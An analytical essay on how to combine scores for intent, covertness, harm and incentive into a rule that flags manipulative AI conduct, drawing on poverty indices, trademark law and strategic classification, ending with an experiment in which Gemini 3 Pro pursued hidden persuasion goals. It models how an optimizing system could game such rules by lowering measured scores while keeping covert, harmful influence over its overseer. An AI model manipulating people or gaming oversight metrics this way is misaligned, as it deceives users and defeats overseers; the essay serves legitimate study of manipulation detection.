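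A 10% chance of a false alarm on each feature makes the disjunctive rule flag about a third of the conduct that has none of the four, just as a 10% chance of overlooking each feature made the conjunctive rule miss about a third of the conduct that has all four. A reviewer who applies the disjunctive rule could also think each feature unlikely and still conclude that the conduct should probably be flagged. If each feature is 20% probable and the four are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

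### A tutor that has to influence its pupils

Some researchers have proposed something close to a one-feature rule. Carroll and colleagues cite work, including a paper by Evans and Kasirzadeh on recommender systems, that classifies all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Such a rule is attractive because it requires no contested judgement about which changes in a person are bad, and no baseline to measure them against.

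Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful only because they do. Their example is software that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of a student's maths exercises. Its designers reward it when students learn better, so it has an incentive to change what they believe about maths. It would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. They add that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get her to learn more maths.

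This tutor might score 0.9 on intent, 0.3 on covertness, 0 on harm and 0.9 on incentive. The disjunctive rule flags it for intent and incentive, regardless of the zero for harm.

To get a permit, the developer would have to remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe several ways to try to remove an incentive for unwanted influence. A developer can limit a system's actions so that they don't affect people, penalize influence heavily, or train the system with a deliberately wrong causal model in which its outputs have no effect on the user. Each of these would remove what makes a tutor worth using.

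The objection is weaker when influence isn't the product. A company that uses an AI system to write software wants working code, and doesn't particularly want the system to get good at winning approval for its plans. It could accept a rule that treats all intentional influence over the overseer as suspect, at least as a first filter that sends cases to a second reviewer. But the rule would also flag explanations of why a plan is good, which an overseer often needs, as in case A.

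### Laundry lists and the word "sick"

In digital ethics, some theories list factors such as undermining autonomy or causing harm, and count influence as manipulative if it satisfies some or all of them. The Cardiff University post calls these "laundry list" theories and gives two examples from 2023, by Botes and by Ienca. "Some or all" leaves open whether one factor is enough or more are needed.

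The post makes three objections. The practical one is that fixing one feature on the list can worsen another. A designer who makes a system more transparent, to avoid covert influence, may also make it more harmful. Krook's point that labelling chatbots may deepen users' trust would be an example. This is a real difficulty, but anyone who cares about both covertness and harm faces it. The conjunctive rule avoids it only by letting the designer fix one problem and ignore the other.

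The moral objection is more damaging to a prohibition. People seem to respond to manipulation in a fairly uniform way, as a problematic form of influence, and it isn't clear why they should if two instances need not share any feature. According to the post, this becomes a legal problem once the category carries bans and punishments. Cases A and D, for example, have no axis in common, yet the disjunctive rule gives both the same verdict and presumably the same fine.

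The theoretical objection is that a list doesn't explain what its items have in common. The post favors continuing to look for a single criterion, and it suggests the manipulator's indifference as a candidate. But many ordinary words work by a list of alternatives without confusing anybody. The linguist Galit Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, argues that "healthy" and "sick" are a pair of this kind. Strictly speaking, a person is healthy only if she is healthy in every relevant respect, whereas one illness is enough to make her sick. Sassoon's explanation is that "sick" means "not healthy", so failing any one of the tests for health makes a person sick. Flu and high blood pressure therefore have something in common, since each is a failure of health.

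Sassoon tested this with exception phrases. An exception needs a general claim, which is why "everyone is happy except for Dan" sounds fine and "someone is happy except for Dan" doesn't. If "healthy" means healthy in all respects, it should accept exceptions, while "sick", which needs only one respect, shouldn't. Online participants rated how natural such sentences sounded from 1 to 7. "Healthy" with an exception, such as high blood pressure, averaged 5.57, while "sick" with an exception, such as normal blood pressure, averaged 2.20. Across 36 adjectives, the more positive a word's connotations, the more it tended to behave like "healthy", with a correlation of 0.71. "Dangerous" was the second most disjunctive word, after "dirty".

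The pattern isn't strict, and many people evidently count someone as healthy who is healthy in most respects. In a second experiment, Sassoon described two men who had taken three medical tests. Dan's results were ideal on two tests and outside the normal range on the third, while Sam's were at the bottom of the normal range on all three. Almost everybody called Sam healthy. The share who said Dan wasn't healthy ranged from 33% to 76% across four groups, and was highest when the tests were for passing illnesses such as flu and participants had to justify their answers.

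Sam, much like case F, is just on the acceptable side of every cutoff, and people were happy to let him pass. That seems right for blood tests, because Sam didn't deliberately set his cholesterol level just inside the normal range.

Sassoon didn't test "manipulative". As a negative word, it should lean towards the disjunctive pattern, and "manipulative except for being open about it" does sound odd. But the disjunctive pattern gives the wrong verdict on case A, where intent and incentive are both high and hardly anyone would speak of manipulation. The reason may be that the four axes don't all describe failures. Hiding one's influence and harming people are plausible ways of failing to treat them fairly, but intending to influence someone and having something to gain are not, since both are true of good teachers.

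On this view "manipulative" resembles "sick" for covertness and harm only, with intent as a separate requirement. The corresponding rule would be:

flag *x* if *i* ≥ 0.5 and (*c* ≥ 0.5 or *h* ≥ 0.5)

It flags B, C and E, but permits A and the tutor as scored above. An optimizer starting from B could lower intent at a cost of 8, or lower both covertness and harm at a cost of 5, so it would become more open and less harmful. That result is attractive, but it depends on the cost of lowering intent staying high, and measured intent might fall without any real change in how the system works.

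### Three out of four

Counting features is the usual compromise between requiring all of them and accepting any one. The table applies this rule to the six cases and to the invented prices for B, again assuming that the losses add up.

| Axes needed for a flag (*k*) | Cases flagged | Share of score combinations flagged | Axes to lower in B | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 1/16 | Covertness | 2 |
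| 3 | B, C | 5/16 | Covertness, harm | 5 |
| 2 | A to E | 11/16 | Covertness, harm, intent | 13 |
| 1 | A to E | 15/16 | All four | 22 |

Setting *k* at 2 is no improvement on the disjunctive rule for these cases, because it still flags the open argument. Setting *k* at 3 flags the guilt trip but not A, and makes B more than twice as hard to disguise or reform as the conjunctive rule does. Given the assumed difficulty of changing each score, the optimizer also ends at a fairly good point, (0.9, 0.49, 0.49, 0.8), which is more open and less harmful than where it began.

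That outcome is luck, though. The rule requires only that no more than two axes stay high, and the optimizer can choose any two of the four. There are six such pairs:

| Axes left high | Conduct that gets a permit |
|---|---|
| Intent, incentive | The open argument in A, or the maths tutor |
| Intent, covertness | The hidden nudge in E |
| Covertness, harm | The misleading framing in D |
| Harm, incentive | The guilt trip in C, once its intent score drops below 0.5 |
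| Intent, harm | Planned, open pressure that hurts the person and that training didn't reward |
| Covertness, incentive | Hidden influence that training rewarded, with no plan and little harm |

Counting features treats all six pairs alike. Hidden, severe harm that scores 0.49 for intent, 1.0 for covertness, 1.0 for harm and 0.49 for incentive is permitted, just as a good argument is. Getting those scores by actually changing B would mean giving up the planning and the reward. But a weak test for intent and an incomplete causal diagram could produce the same scores without the system giving up either.

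If a deployed system's incentive score is already high and fixed, only three of the pairs remain, each combining incentive with one other axis. The system can then keep only one of intent, covertness and harm high. This is a tighter constraint, but if all three are equally hard to lower, nothing in particular steers the system toward keeping the one that does least damage.

A rule that requires three features can still flag the tutor. Its students may know that software picks their exercises but not how it picks them. If a reviewer counts that as covertness and raises the covertness score from 0.3 to 0.6, the tutor meets the threshold on three axes and is flagged, even though its harm score is still zero.

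### What poverty researchers do

Economists have studied the same choice in depth, because a person can be poor in several ways at once. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set two kinds of cut-off. One determines whether a person is deprived in a given dimension, such as health or education. The other is the number of deprivations at which the person counts as poor. Earlier researchers had used similar counts without working out the general method. For instance, a 1985 study of poverty in Britain counted people as poor if they had at least 3 out of 26 deprivations.

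Alkire and Foster reject both extremes as general methods, for reasons that also apply to manipulation. Counting anyone with a single deprivation as poor will often include most of the population when there are many dimensions, and one deprivation may reflect something other than poverty. Requiring every deprivation misses someone who is healthy but deprived in every other dimension. According to *Counting Approaches*, a survey of such methods, researchers have mostly required one deprivation or an intermediate number, and have rarely required all of them.

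Lawmakers writing prohibitions on manipulation have instead required every condition to be met, as in the EU's AI Act. The difference probably has less to do with the concepts than with the consequences of the verdict. Wrongly counting a household as poor may mean helping someone who didn't need it, whereas a wrong finding of manipulation can mean an enormous fine.

Counting how many dimensions pass their cut-offs has an advantage when a dimension is as hard to measure as intent. A reviewer only needs to know which side of the cut-off a system is on, not whether an intent score of 0.8 means twice as much intent as 0.4. Stretching or squeezing a dimension's scale therefore doesn't change any system's status, as long as the cut-off moves with it.

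The method ignores how far each score is from the cutoff. With a count of three, conduct at (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0) gets a flag and conduct at (0.49, 1.0, 1.0, 0.49) doesn't. Alkire and Foster acknowledge that a yes-or-no count of deprivations ignores their depth, and they offer measures that restore some of that information. The simplest multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations that poor people have. With *k* = 3, two of the six cases get a flag, and those two together meet the cutoff on seven of a possible eight axes, so the result is 2/6 × 7/8, or about 0.29. A further version multiplies this by the average depth of the deprivations, and another squares each depth so that the deepest deprivations count most.

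These refinements all apply after the method has decided who is poor. A regulator could copy them to make fines rise with the seriousness of the conduct, but they wouldn't change the verdict on a system that had fallen below the required count. The method deliberately replaces the data of people below that count with zeros. In a report on manipulation built this way, the hidden harm in D would not appear, and the total would be the same even if D's harm score rose to 1.0, so an auditor should publish the raw scores too.

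Alkire and Foster also allow unequal weights, which is the natural response to the six pairs of axes. One of their examples gives half of the total weight to a single dimension and splits the rest evenly. If harm gets half the weight among four axes, it counts for 2 and each of the others for two thirds. With a threshold of 2, the rule flags conduct that meets the cut-off for harm or for all three of the others. With a slightly higher threshold, such as 2.5, it flags only conduct that meets the cut-offs for harm and at least one other axis.

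Either version flags B, C and D and permits A, E and F. The version at 2.5 also permits the tutor, even with the higher covertness score. An optimizer starting from B would then lower harm, at a cost of 3, because lowering all three other axes costs 19. This is the improvement that the person being influenced most needs. The rule also makes the harm score as critical as the significant-harm clause is in the AI Act, and raises the same concern about harm just below the threshold.

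### More or less manipulative

A count used to decide who gets flagged is a bad way to decide who is worse. Sassoon's wider theory has a third type of adjective besides "healthy" and "sick". An example is "intelligent", which applies to someone who meets the standard on some number of dimensions. Sassoon tentatively uses the same three patterns for comparisons such as "healthier than". In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) argue that each pattern gives implausible results when used to compare people.

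Their objections are easy to reproduce with scores for manipulation:

- If "at least as manipulative" means scoring at least as high on some axis, then the open argument in A is at least as manipulative as the hidden pressure in B, because both score 0.9 on intent.
- If it means scoring at least as high on every axis, D and E can't be ranked at all. D is more harmful, while E is more intentional and more covert.
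- If it means meeting at least as many cut-offs, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1) ties with (1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.4), although the second is higher on all four axes.

A regulator can still count the axes met to reach a yes-or-no verdict, but that count is a poor basis for setting fines, or for saying that a new version of a system is less manipulative than the old one.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden also give a reason to doubt that dimensions should count equally. Rules for combining votes usually treat voters alike out of fairness, but dimensions aren't people and have no claim to equal treatment. They think many words with several dimensions are vague because there is more than one admissible way to combine the dimensions. A sentence using such a word is then determinately true only if it is true under every admissible rule.

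Suppose we drop the counting rules with *k* at 1 or 2, because they flag open argument. Four rules remain: the conjunctive rule, the count of three, the rule that requires harm and one other axis, and the rule that requires intent together with covertness or harm. All four flag B, and none flags A or F. This agreement is partly by construction, since A was used to exclude rules. The four rules disagree about C, D and E, the cases on which thoughtful people also disagree. The hidden nudge in E is an especially good candidate for real vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent but agree much less on how to identify it, and the disagreement is clearest over nudges.

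If the word is vague in this way, a legislator can't decide what to do about C, D and E by studying its ordinary use more closely, and has to choose between the rules by what each permits. An overseer who approves an AI system's plans is harmed little if E is permitted, but is misled and left worse off if D is. That favours a rule that gives harm more weight than the other axes.

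## What trade-offs does a weighted score allow?

Unlike a count of the axes met, a weighted score uses the size of every score. It flags conduct if the weighted total reaches a single cut-off *T*:

flag *x* if *w*₁*i* + *w*₂*c* + *w*₃*h* + *w*₄*n* ≥ *T*

If the weights add up to 1, the total is a weighted average of the four scores. With weights of 0.25 each and *T* = 0.5, the mild conduct at (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0) gets 0.38 and the severe conduct at (0.49, 1.0, 1.0, 0.49) gets 0.745. This reverses both verdicts from the count of three.

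A weighted score does less well on the six cases. The table gives their totals with equal weights, and with half the weight on harm and a sixth on each of the other axes. It also includes the maths tutor, which scored (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0.9).

| Case | Equal weights | Half the weight on harm |
|---|---|---|
| A, open argument | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| B, hidden pressure | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| C, open guilt trip | 0.65 | 0.67 |
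| D, copied misleading framing | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| E, hidden beneficial nudge | 0.525 | 0.38 |
| F, middling on every axis | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Maths tutor | 0.525 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the rule flags B, C, E and the tutor. It permits D, which misleads the overseer and leaves her worse off, and gives it the same total as the open argument in A. In an equally weighted average, a 0.7 for harm counts the same as a 0.7 for incentive.

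Putting half the weight on harm fixes these cases. The rule then flags B, C and D and permits the rest, just as Alkire and Foster's method did when harm had half the weight. (Whether scores of such different kinds can be added together at all is a separate problem.)

### Weights as exchange rates

A weighted score has a flat decision boundary, so if intent and incentive stay fixed, the boundary is a straight line on a graph of covertness and harm. Its slope depends on the ratio of their weights, *w*₂ and *w*₃. If conduct becomes less covert by some amount, its harm can rise by *w*₂/*w*₃ times that amount without changing the total score. With equal weights, a one-point drop in covertness offsets a one-point rise in harm. If harm has a weight of one half and covertness one sixth, the same drop offsets only a third of a point of harm.

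Because the boundary is flat, the rate of exchange between two given scores is the same everywhere. A reviewer might accept a little more harm in return for more openness when harm is at 0.1 but refuse the same trade when harm is at 0.9, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

In Case B, with equal weights, removing all of the covertness still leaves a total of 0.625, and removing any other single feature leaves at least as much. Lowering one score is therefore not enough to get the conduct permitted, whereas under the conjunctive rule it was enough to bring covertness just below 0.5. Lowering two scores together can be enough, because intent at 0.9 and harm at 0.8 contribute only 0.425 to the total, and the conduct is permitted once covertness and incentive add up to less than 0.3. The weighted rule then allows the system to plan serious harm to its overseer, as long as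 it is nearly open about it and training gave it almost no incentive.

### When one axis is required, or enough

A weighted score can make an axis mandatory even if nobody intended it. If every axis except harm has the highest possible score, together they contribute 1 − *w*₃. When that is less than *T*, conduct with a harm score of zero can't be flagged. An axis is therefore mandatory when its weight is greater than 1 − *T*.

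A high score on one axis can also be enough for a flag. If harm scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the total is *w*₃, so harm is sufficient when its weight is at least *T*. This happens when *T* = 0.5 and harm has half the weight. But the conduct could be an honest mistake, such as bad advice that the system gave openly, with no plan and nothing to gain, and calling that manipulation seems plainly wrong. Cutting harm's weight slightly, to 0.48, avoids the problem without changing any verdict in the table.

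With four equal weights, every axis is necessary only if *T* is above 0.75, and each is sufficient only if *T* is 0.25 or lower. Between those values, the other axes can offset a low score on any one axis.

Raising *T* above 0.75 combines the conjunctive rule with a weighted score only weakly, because every axis becomes necessary but the minimum score can be low. At *T* = 0.8, conduct can score as little as 0.2 on one axis and still reach the cut-off if the other three are at 1.0. Raising that minimum to 0.5 takes a cut-off of 0.875, and B, with its total of 0.85, would then get a permit. A developer who wants every feature to be present at 0.5 or more should make that a separate requirement instead of relying on the weights.

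### Where an optimizer puts its effort

Under a weighted score, an optimizer lowers whichever score loses the least reward for a given cut in the total. This depends on the reward lost per unit of reduction in a score, divided by that score's weight. With equal weights and the hypothetical losses given earlier for B, the optimizer removes covertness entirely, losing 4.5 units of reward, and then brings harm down to just under 0.3, losing another 5. It keeps half a unit of its original 10, whereas under the conjunctive rule it lost only 2.

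With half the weight on harm, the optimizer reduces harm first, because each cut in harm now counts three times as much as a cut in covertness and loses only twice as many units. It stops near (0.9, 0.9, 0.13, 0.8), having lost about 6.7 units. The conduct is now close to the hidden nudge in E. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the same system moves towards openness but still does some harm, or moves towards harmlessness but stays as covert as before.

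These results assume that, on each axis, every unit of reduction causes the same loss. If the loss per unit grows as the cut deepens, the optimizer spreads its cuts across the axes. Suppose that each loss grows with the square of the cut, and that equal cuts on different axes cause losses in the same ratios as before. With equal weights, the optimizer then lowers all four scores and ends near (0.72, 0.17, 0.43, 0.68).

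The discussion so far assumes that a lower score reflects a real change in conduct. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) studied what happens when an agent can also put effort into changing the measurements themselves. Earlier research on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to rules that sort them, had mostly treated every such response as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that some responses are improvements, which an evaluator would want to encourage.

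In this model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only the features they raise, such as test scores. The agent chooses the mix of actions that gives the best result under the evaluator's rule.

Their main example is a student with a test and some homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. The teacher can still get the student to spend every hour studying, even though studying is the slower way to raise either mark. If each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4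 points, so the student cheats.

Weights can make studying worthwhile if cheating and copying would take longer to produce the same effect. To replace one hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take 48 minutes. The student could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the marks further, so no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile.

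The example also applies to manipulation. Suppose that a unit of effort spent on treating the overseer better lowers both the covertness score and the harm score by 0.02, while a unit spent on just one of the measurements lowers that score by 0.03 without changing the conduct. With equal weights, better treatment lowers the total more. But if harm has more than twice the weight of covertness, working on the harm measurement alone lowers the total more. The rule with half the weight on harm gives it three times the weight of covertness, so on these numbers that rule would encourage the wrong kind of effort. Weighting one axis heavily has this drawback even if that axis matters most.

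Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a weighted sum can induce any division of effort that another rule can, provided that under that rule raising a feature never worsens the agent's outcome and there is always some feature the agent can raise to improve it. So a developer who finds that no set of weights produces honest improvement won't succeed with another formula of that kind, and would do better to improve the measurements.

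Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem fits a penalty that changes continuously during training better than a yes-or-no verdict, under which a system gains nothing from improving further once it has a permit. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to the verdict case because its agents try to pass a classifier with reasonably high probability. It also allows for nonlinear costs and for agents who don't fully understand the rule. The right weights are also hard to find. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort affects the features, which a developer may not. They also show that the sets of weights that induce a given kind of effort can be scattered, so a compromise between two effective sets may be ineffective.

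Keeping the weights secret is a weak defence. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a rule's decisions tend to reveal information about it, and a system in training may receive very many of them.

### From the lowest score to the highest

The weighted average lies between the minimum, which the conjunctive rule checks, and the maximum, which the disjunctive rule checks. All three belong to one family, the power means:

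*M*ₚ = (*w*₁*i*ᵖ + *w*₂*c*ᵖ + *w*₃*h*ᵖ + *w*₄*n*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* sets how much influence low scores have compared with high ones. At *p* = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its weight. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the minimum, and as *p* rises without limit, it approaches the maximum. With equal weights, the six cases come out like this:

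| Case | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.475 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.475 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.525 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Flagged at 0.5 | B | B, C | B, C, E | A to E | A to E |

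The choice of *p* determines how far a low score can offset a high one. It doesn't help distinguish D from E, since no column flags the harmful conduct in D while permitting the beneficial nudge in E. Only unequal weights can separate the two cases.

The geometric mean has the advantage of flagging the guilt trip while permitting the nudge. It also permits the tutor, whose harm score of zero makes the product zero. But it has the same weakness as the conjunctive rule, because any one score close to zero can be enough to get a case permitted. To get B permitted, the optimizer only has to lower covertness to just under 0.11, which loses about 4 units of reward, and can leave harm at 0.8.

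Under the geometric mean, the exchange rate between scores also varies, because a change of a given size in one score affects the result more when that score is closer to zero. With covertness at 0.10 and harm at 0.80, lowering covertness by 0.01 lets harm rise by almost 0.09 without changing the combined score. Few people would choose that rate, but a developer could easily adopt the formula without noticing it.

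### The price of a year of life

A similar trade-off led the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) to change the formula for its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean, which treated the three components as perfect substitutes, so a gain in one could make up for a loss in another at a constant rate. The UNDP then switched to a geometric mean.

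In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated the new exchange rates, meaning how much extra income a country would need to offset the loss of one year of life expectancy and keep its index the same. The amount was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore have counted as an improvement in human development.

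The change of formula lowered the index's value for a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. In a geometric mean, a change in a component near the bottom of its scale moves the score most, and in Zimbabwe that component was income. Income also enters the index as a logarithm, so an extra dollar already counted for more in a poor country under the old formula. But Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) attributes the large fall in the value of longevity to the switch to the geometric mean. By contrast, the paper found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

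Francisco Rodríguez, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied that these trade-offs were not relevant to the index and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Ravallion pointed out in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that Rodríguez also faulted the old index for its constant trade-offs. Ravallion's reply seems fair, since the UNDP itself changed the formula because of how one component substitutes for another.

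In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) gave a better defence of the Human Development Index, agreeing that Ravallion's alternative has more sensible trade-offs but finding that the index ranks countries more sensibly. A formula can therefore do well on the cases people look at and still contain trade-offs that nobody would defend. A developer scoring manipulation should check both the verdicts and the trade-offs. The geometric mean's verdicts on the six cases are reasonable, but they don't show what happens when covertness is near 0.1.

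### Where the weights come from

A developer could set the weights equal, ask experts, or choose weights for the effort they induce, as Kleinberg and Raghavan do. The developer could also collect past verdicts by human reviewers and calculate which weights best reproduce them. This last method assumes that the reviewers were weighing the features, so it may be less objective than it sounds.

American trademark law is a good test of that assumption. To decide whether one company's trademark infringes another's, courts ask whether consumers are likely to confuse the two. Each federal circuit has its own list of factors, including the similarity of the marks, how closely related the goods are, the strength of the plaintiff's mark, evidence of actual confusion and the defendant's intent. Courts regularly say that no single factor is decisive.

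Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, checked this against what judges did. He began with 1,252 federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 and kept the 364 that applied a test in some depth. Removing counterfeiting cases and others likely to skew the results left 331. For each opinion, he recorded how the court decided each factor. He did all the coding himself, which he acknowledges is a significant limitation.

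In their written opinions, the judges appeared to use a weighted score. They went through the factors one at a time and often balanced them at the end. But in the 192 opinions from preliminary injunctions and trials without a jury, the similarity of the marks alone predicted 90% of the outcomes. Adding how closely related the goods were raised this to 96%. Checking up to five factors in sequence raised it to 97%, using an average of only 2.22 factors per case.

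Some factors behaved like the necessary and sufficient axes described above. The defendant won in all 71 opinions where the court did not find that similarity favoured confusion. The plaintiff won in all 65 where the court found both similar marks and an intent to confuse. Beebe concludes that the test is a balancing exercise in theory and "a complex of per se rules" in practice. He doesn't think this makes the decisions bad, because relying on a few good clues can be as accurate as weighing everything.

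Judges' findings on the less important factors tended to match the overall result, a pattern Beebe calls stampeding. Of the 78 preliminary injunction opinions that found confusion likely, 28 found that every factor pointed that way. Among 49 opinions that found both bad intent and actual confusion, 34 found that every factor pointed the same way. Beebe takes this as evidence that judges decide the outcome from a few core factors and then adjust their findings on the rest to fit. Some of the agreement could arise without any adjustment, since a company that sets out to copy a trademark will usually end up with a similar one. But these were mostly disputes that the parties had failed to settle, where one would expect the factors to be more mixed.

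If reviewers of AI systems behave the same way, their past verdicts won't reveal stable weights. Beebe rejected standard regression for his data, partly because the factors were so strongly correlated that it couldn't separate their effects. A developer who fitted weights to such verdicts might predict the reviewers' decisions well and still learn little about how much each feature mattered to them.

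Choosing the weights in advance doesn't solve this, because one striking score can still lead a reviewer to change the others. Suppose a reviewer is struck by the high intent score in case A and, without quite noticing, raises each of the other three scores by 0.1. With equal weights, the total goes from 0.475 to 0.55, and the rule flags an open argument. Intent has then had more influence on the total than its one-quarter weight was meant to allow.

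Double counting has a similar effect. Beebe found that in 58 of the 102 opinions with a finding of bad faith, the court had inferred it at least partly from the similarity of the marks and the defendant's knowledge of the plaintiff's mark. Similarity then counted once as its own factor and again as evidence of intent. A reviewer who infers that a system planned its influence because it hid that influence also counts the hiding twice. If the intent score copies the covertness score, covertness gets half the total weight in a rule meant to weight the four axes equally. Having different people score each axis would help with stampeding, but they could still rely on the same evidence.

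Beebe recommends a short list of three or four core factors, with any threshold requirement placed first. *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, a later study, also favours a short list. It calls actual confusion, similarity and competitive proximity a "potent trio" for guiding judges, a trio that does not include intent. Beebe had found intent nearly decisive in practice, even in New York's federal circuit, where the appeal court had called it largely irrelevant to whether consumers are confused. He thinks courts that want to punish bad faith should do so openly, instead of letting it distort a finding about consumers. For manipulation, that means giving intent a larger weight or its own requirement, if it deserves one, and scoring covertness and harm as though the reviewer knew nothing about intent.

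## Can scores of such different kinds be added at all?

In a weighted score, covertness and harm can be exchanged at a fixed rate. Pounds and euros can be exchanged this way because both measure money, but the four axes have no common unit. They also don't describe the same object, since incentive is a fact about training while covertness and harm are facts about a particular person.

So far each piece of conduct has had one score per axis. But an auditor of a deployed system examines one training set-up and perhaps a million conversations. Incentive gets a single score for all the conversations, while covertness and harm scores can differ between two people who read the same message. The auditor therefore has to combine scores across people before combining them across axes, and how they do this can change the verdict.

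Suppose intent and incentive are both high. For half the users, covertness is 0.9 and harm is 0.2, and for the other half the scores are reversed. Both averages are 0.55, so a conjunctive rule with cut-offs of 0.5 flags the system, although no user experienced influence that was both hidden and harmful. Now suppose one user in twenty gets 0.9 on both axes and everyone else gets 0.1. Both averages are 0.14, so the rule does not flag the system, although some users did experience such influence. Applying the rule to each user and then counting the flags avoids both mistakes, but someone must still decide how many flags are too many.

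### What the measurements lack

Carroll and colleagues review proposals for measuring each axis and find a different gap in each.

To assess incentive, an analyst has to look at the training data as well as the objective that developers gave the system, because a system can learn manipulation by imitation. Incentive also depends on how easily the system can influence people and how far ahead it optimizes. A recommender system can't make someone addicted in one step, but it might over many steps. When the paper appeared in 2023, no existing work had applied causal influence diagrams to language models.

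The main tests for intent depend on what the system expected to happen and how much it valued the result. In a language model both are usually implicit, so a reviewer can't look them up. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, will eventually help.

Covertness could be measured by how poorly people understand the system. Researchers can test this, for instance by asking people to predict what a model will do. But even designers don't fully understand their own models, so nearly every modern system might score high on this measure, including honest ones.

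For harm, some researchers estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without the system and treat any difference from the actual shift as suspect. This leaves open whether the shift without the system is a good standard, because people left alone may also become more polarized. Another approach is to ask users beforehand how they want to be influenced, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, but the platform has an obvious conflict of interest about the answer.

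If the four scores were noisy measurements of the same quantity, adding them would be a good idea because their errors would partly cancel. The scores would also tend to rise and fall together, and one large experiment offers some evidence on whether they do.

### An experiment on attempts and results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) reports nine experiments on the language model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. The paper distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

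Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to split money between two funds. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while it pursued a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. There were two versions of its instructions:

- Under **explicit steering**, the instructions told the model to use specific manipulative cues.
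- Under **non-explicit steering**, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the others, they could ask to consult an adviser, and could stake bonus money on their investment strategy or trade it for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

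To measure the process, the researchers had another language model check every response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If more attempts meant more success, participants' beliefs should have moved much further under explicit steering.

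They hardly did. The table covers participants who started out neutral or already leaning the way the model or the cards argued. It gives the share whose belief grew stronger, meaning that it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Domain | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
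| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In public policy, the only domain with cue rates, both chat groups moved more than the card readers but did not differ significantly from each other. The result was similar among participants who began on the opposite side: 49% switched under explicit steering, 46% under non-explicit steering and 31% after reading the cards. Explicit steering did make a significant difference to some outcomes elsewhere, including the finance figures in the table.

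The table also shows how much an outcome measure depends on its baseline. Compared with the cards, explicit steering multiplied the odds of a stronger belief by 4.76 in finance but only 1.04 in health. Yet beliefs grew stronger in a larger share of the health participants than of the finance participants. The health cards, which the researchers wrote as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

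Even two measures of outcome could give conflicting results. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action than those in the other countries, but fewer of them came to hold their belief more strongly.

The individual cues correlated with success in different directions. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in belief and behaviour, while those in which the model maligned some other group, or raised doubts about people and institutions around the participant, tended to produce more change in belief. These correlations are weak evidence, because the researchers did not correct for the number of relationships they tested. Causation could also run the other way, if the model turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

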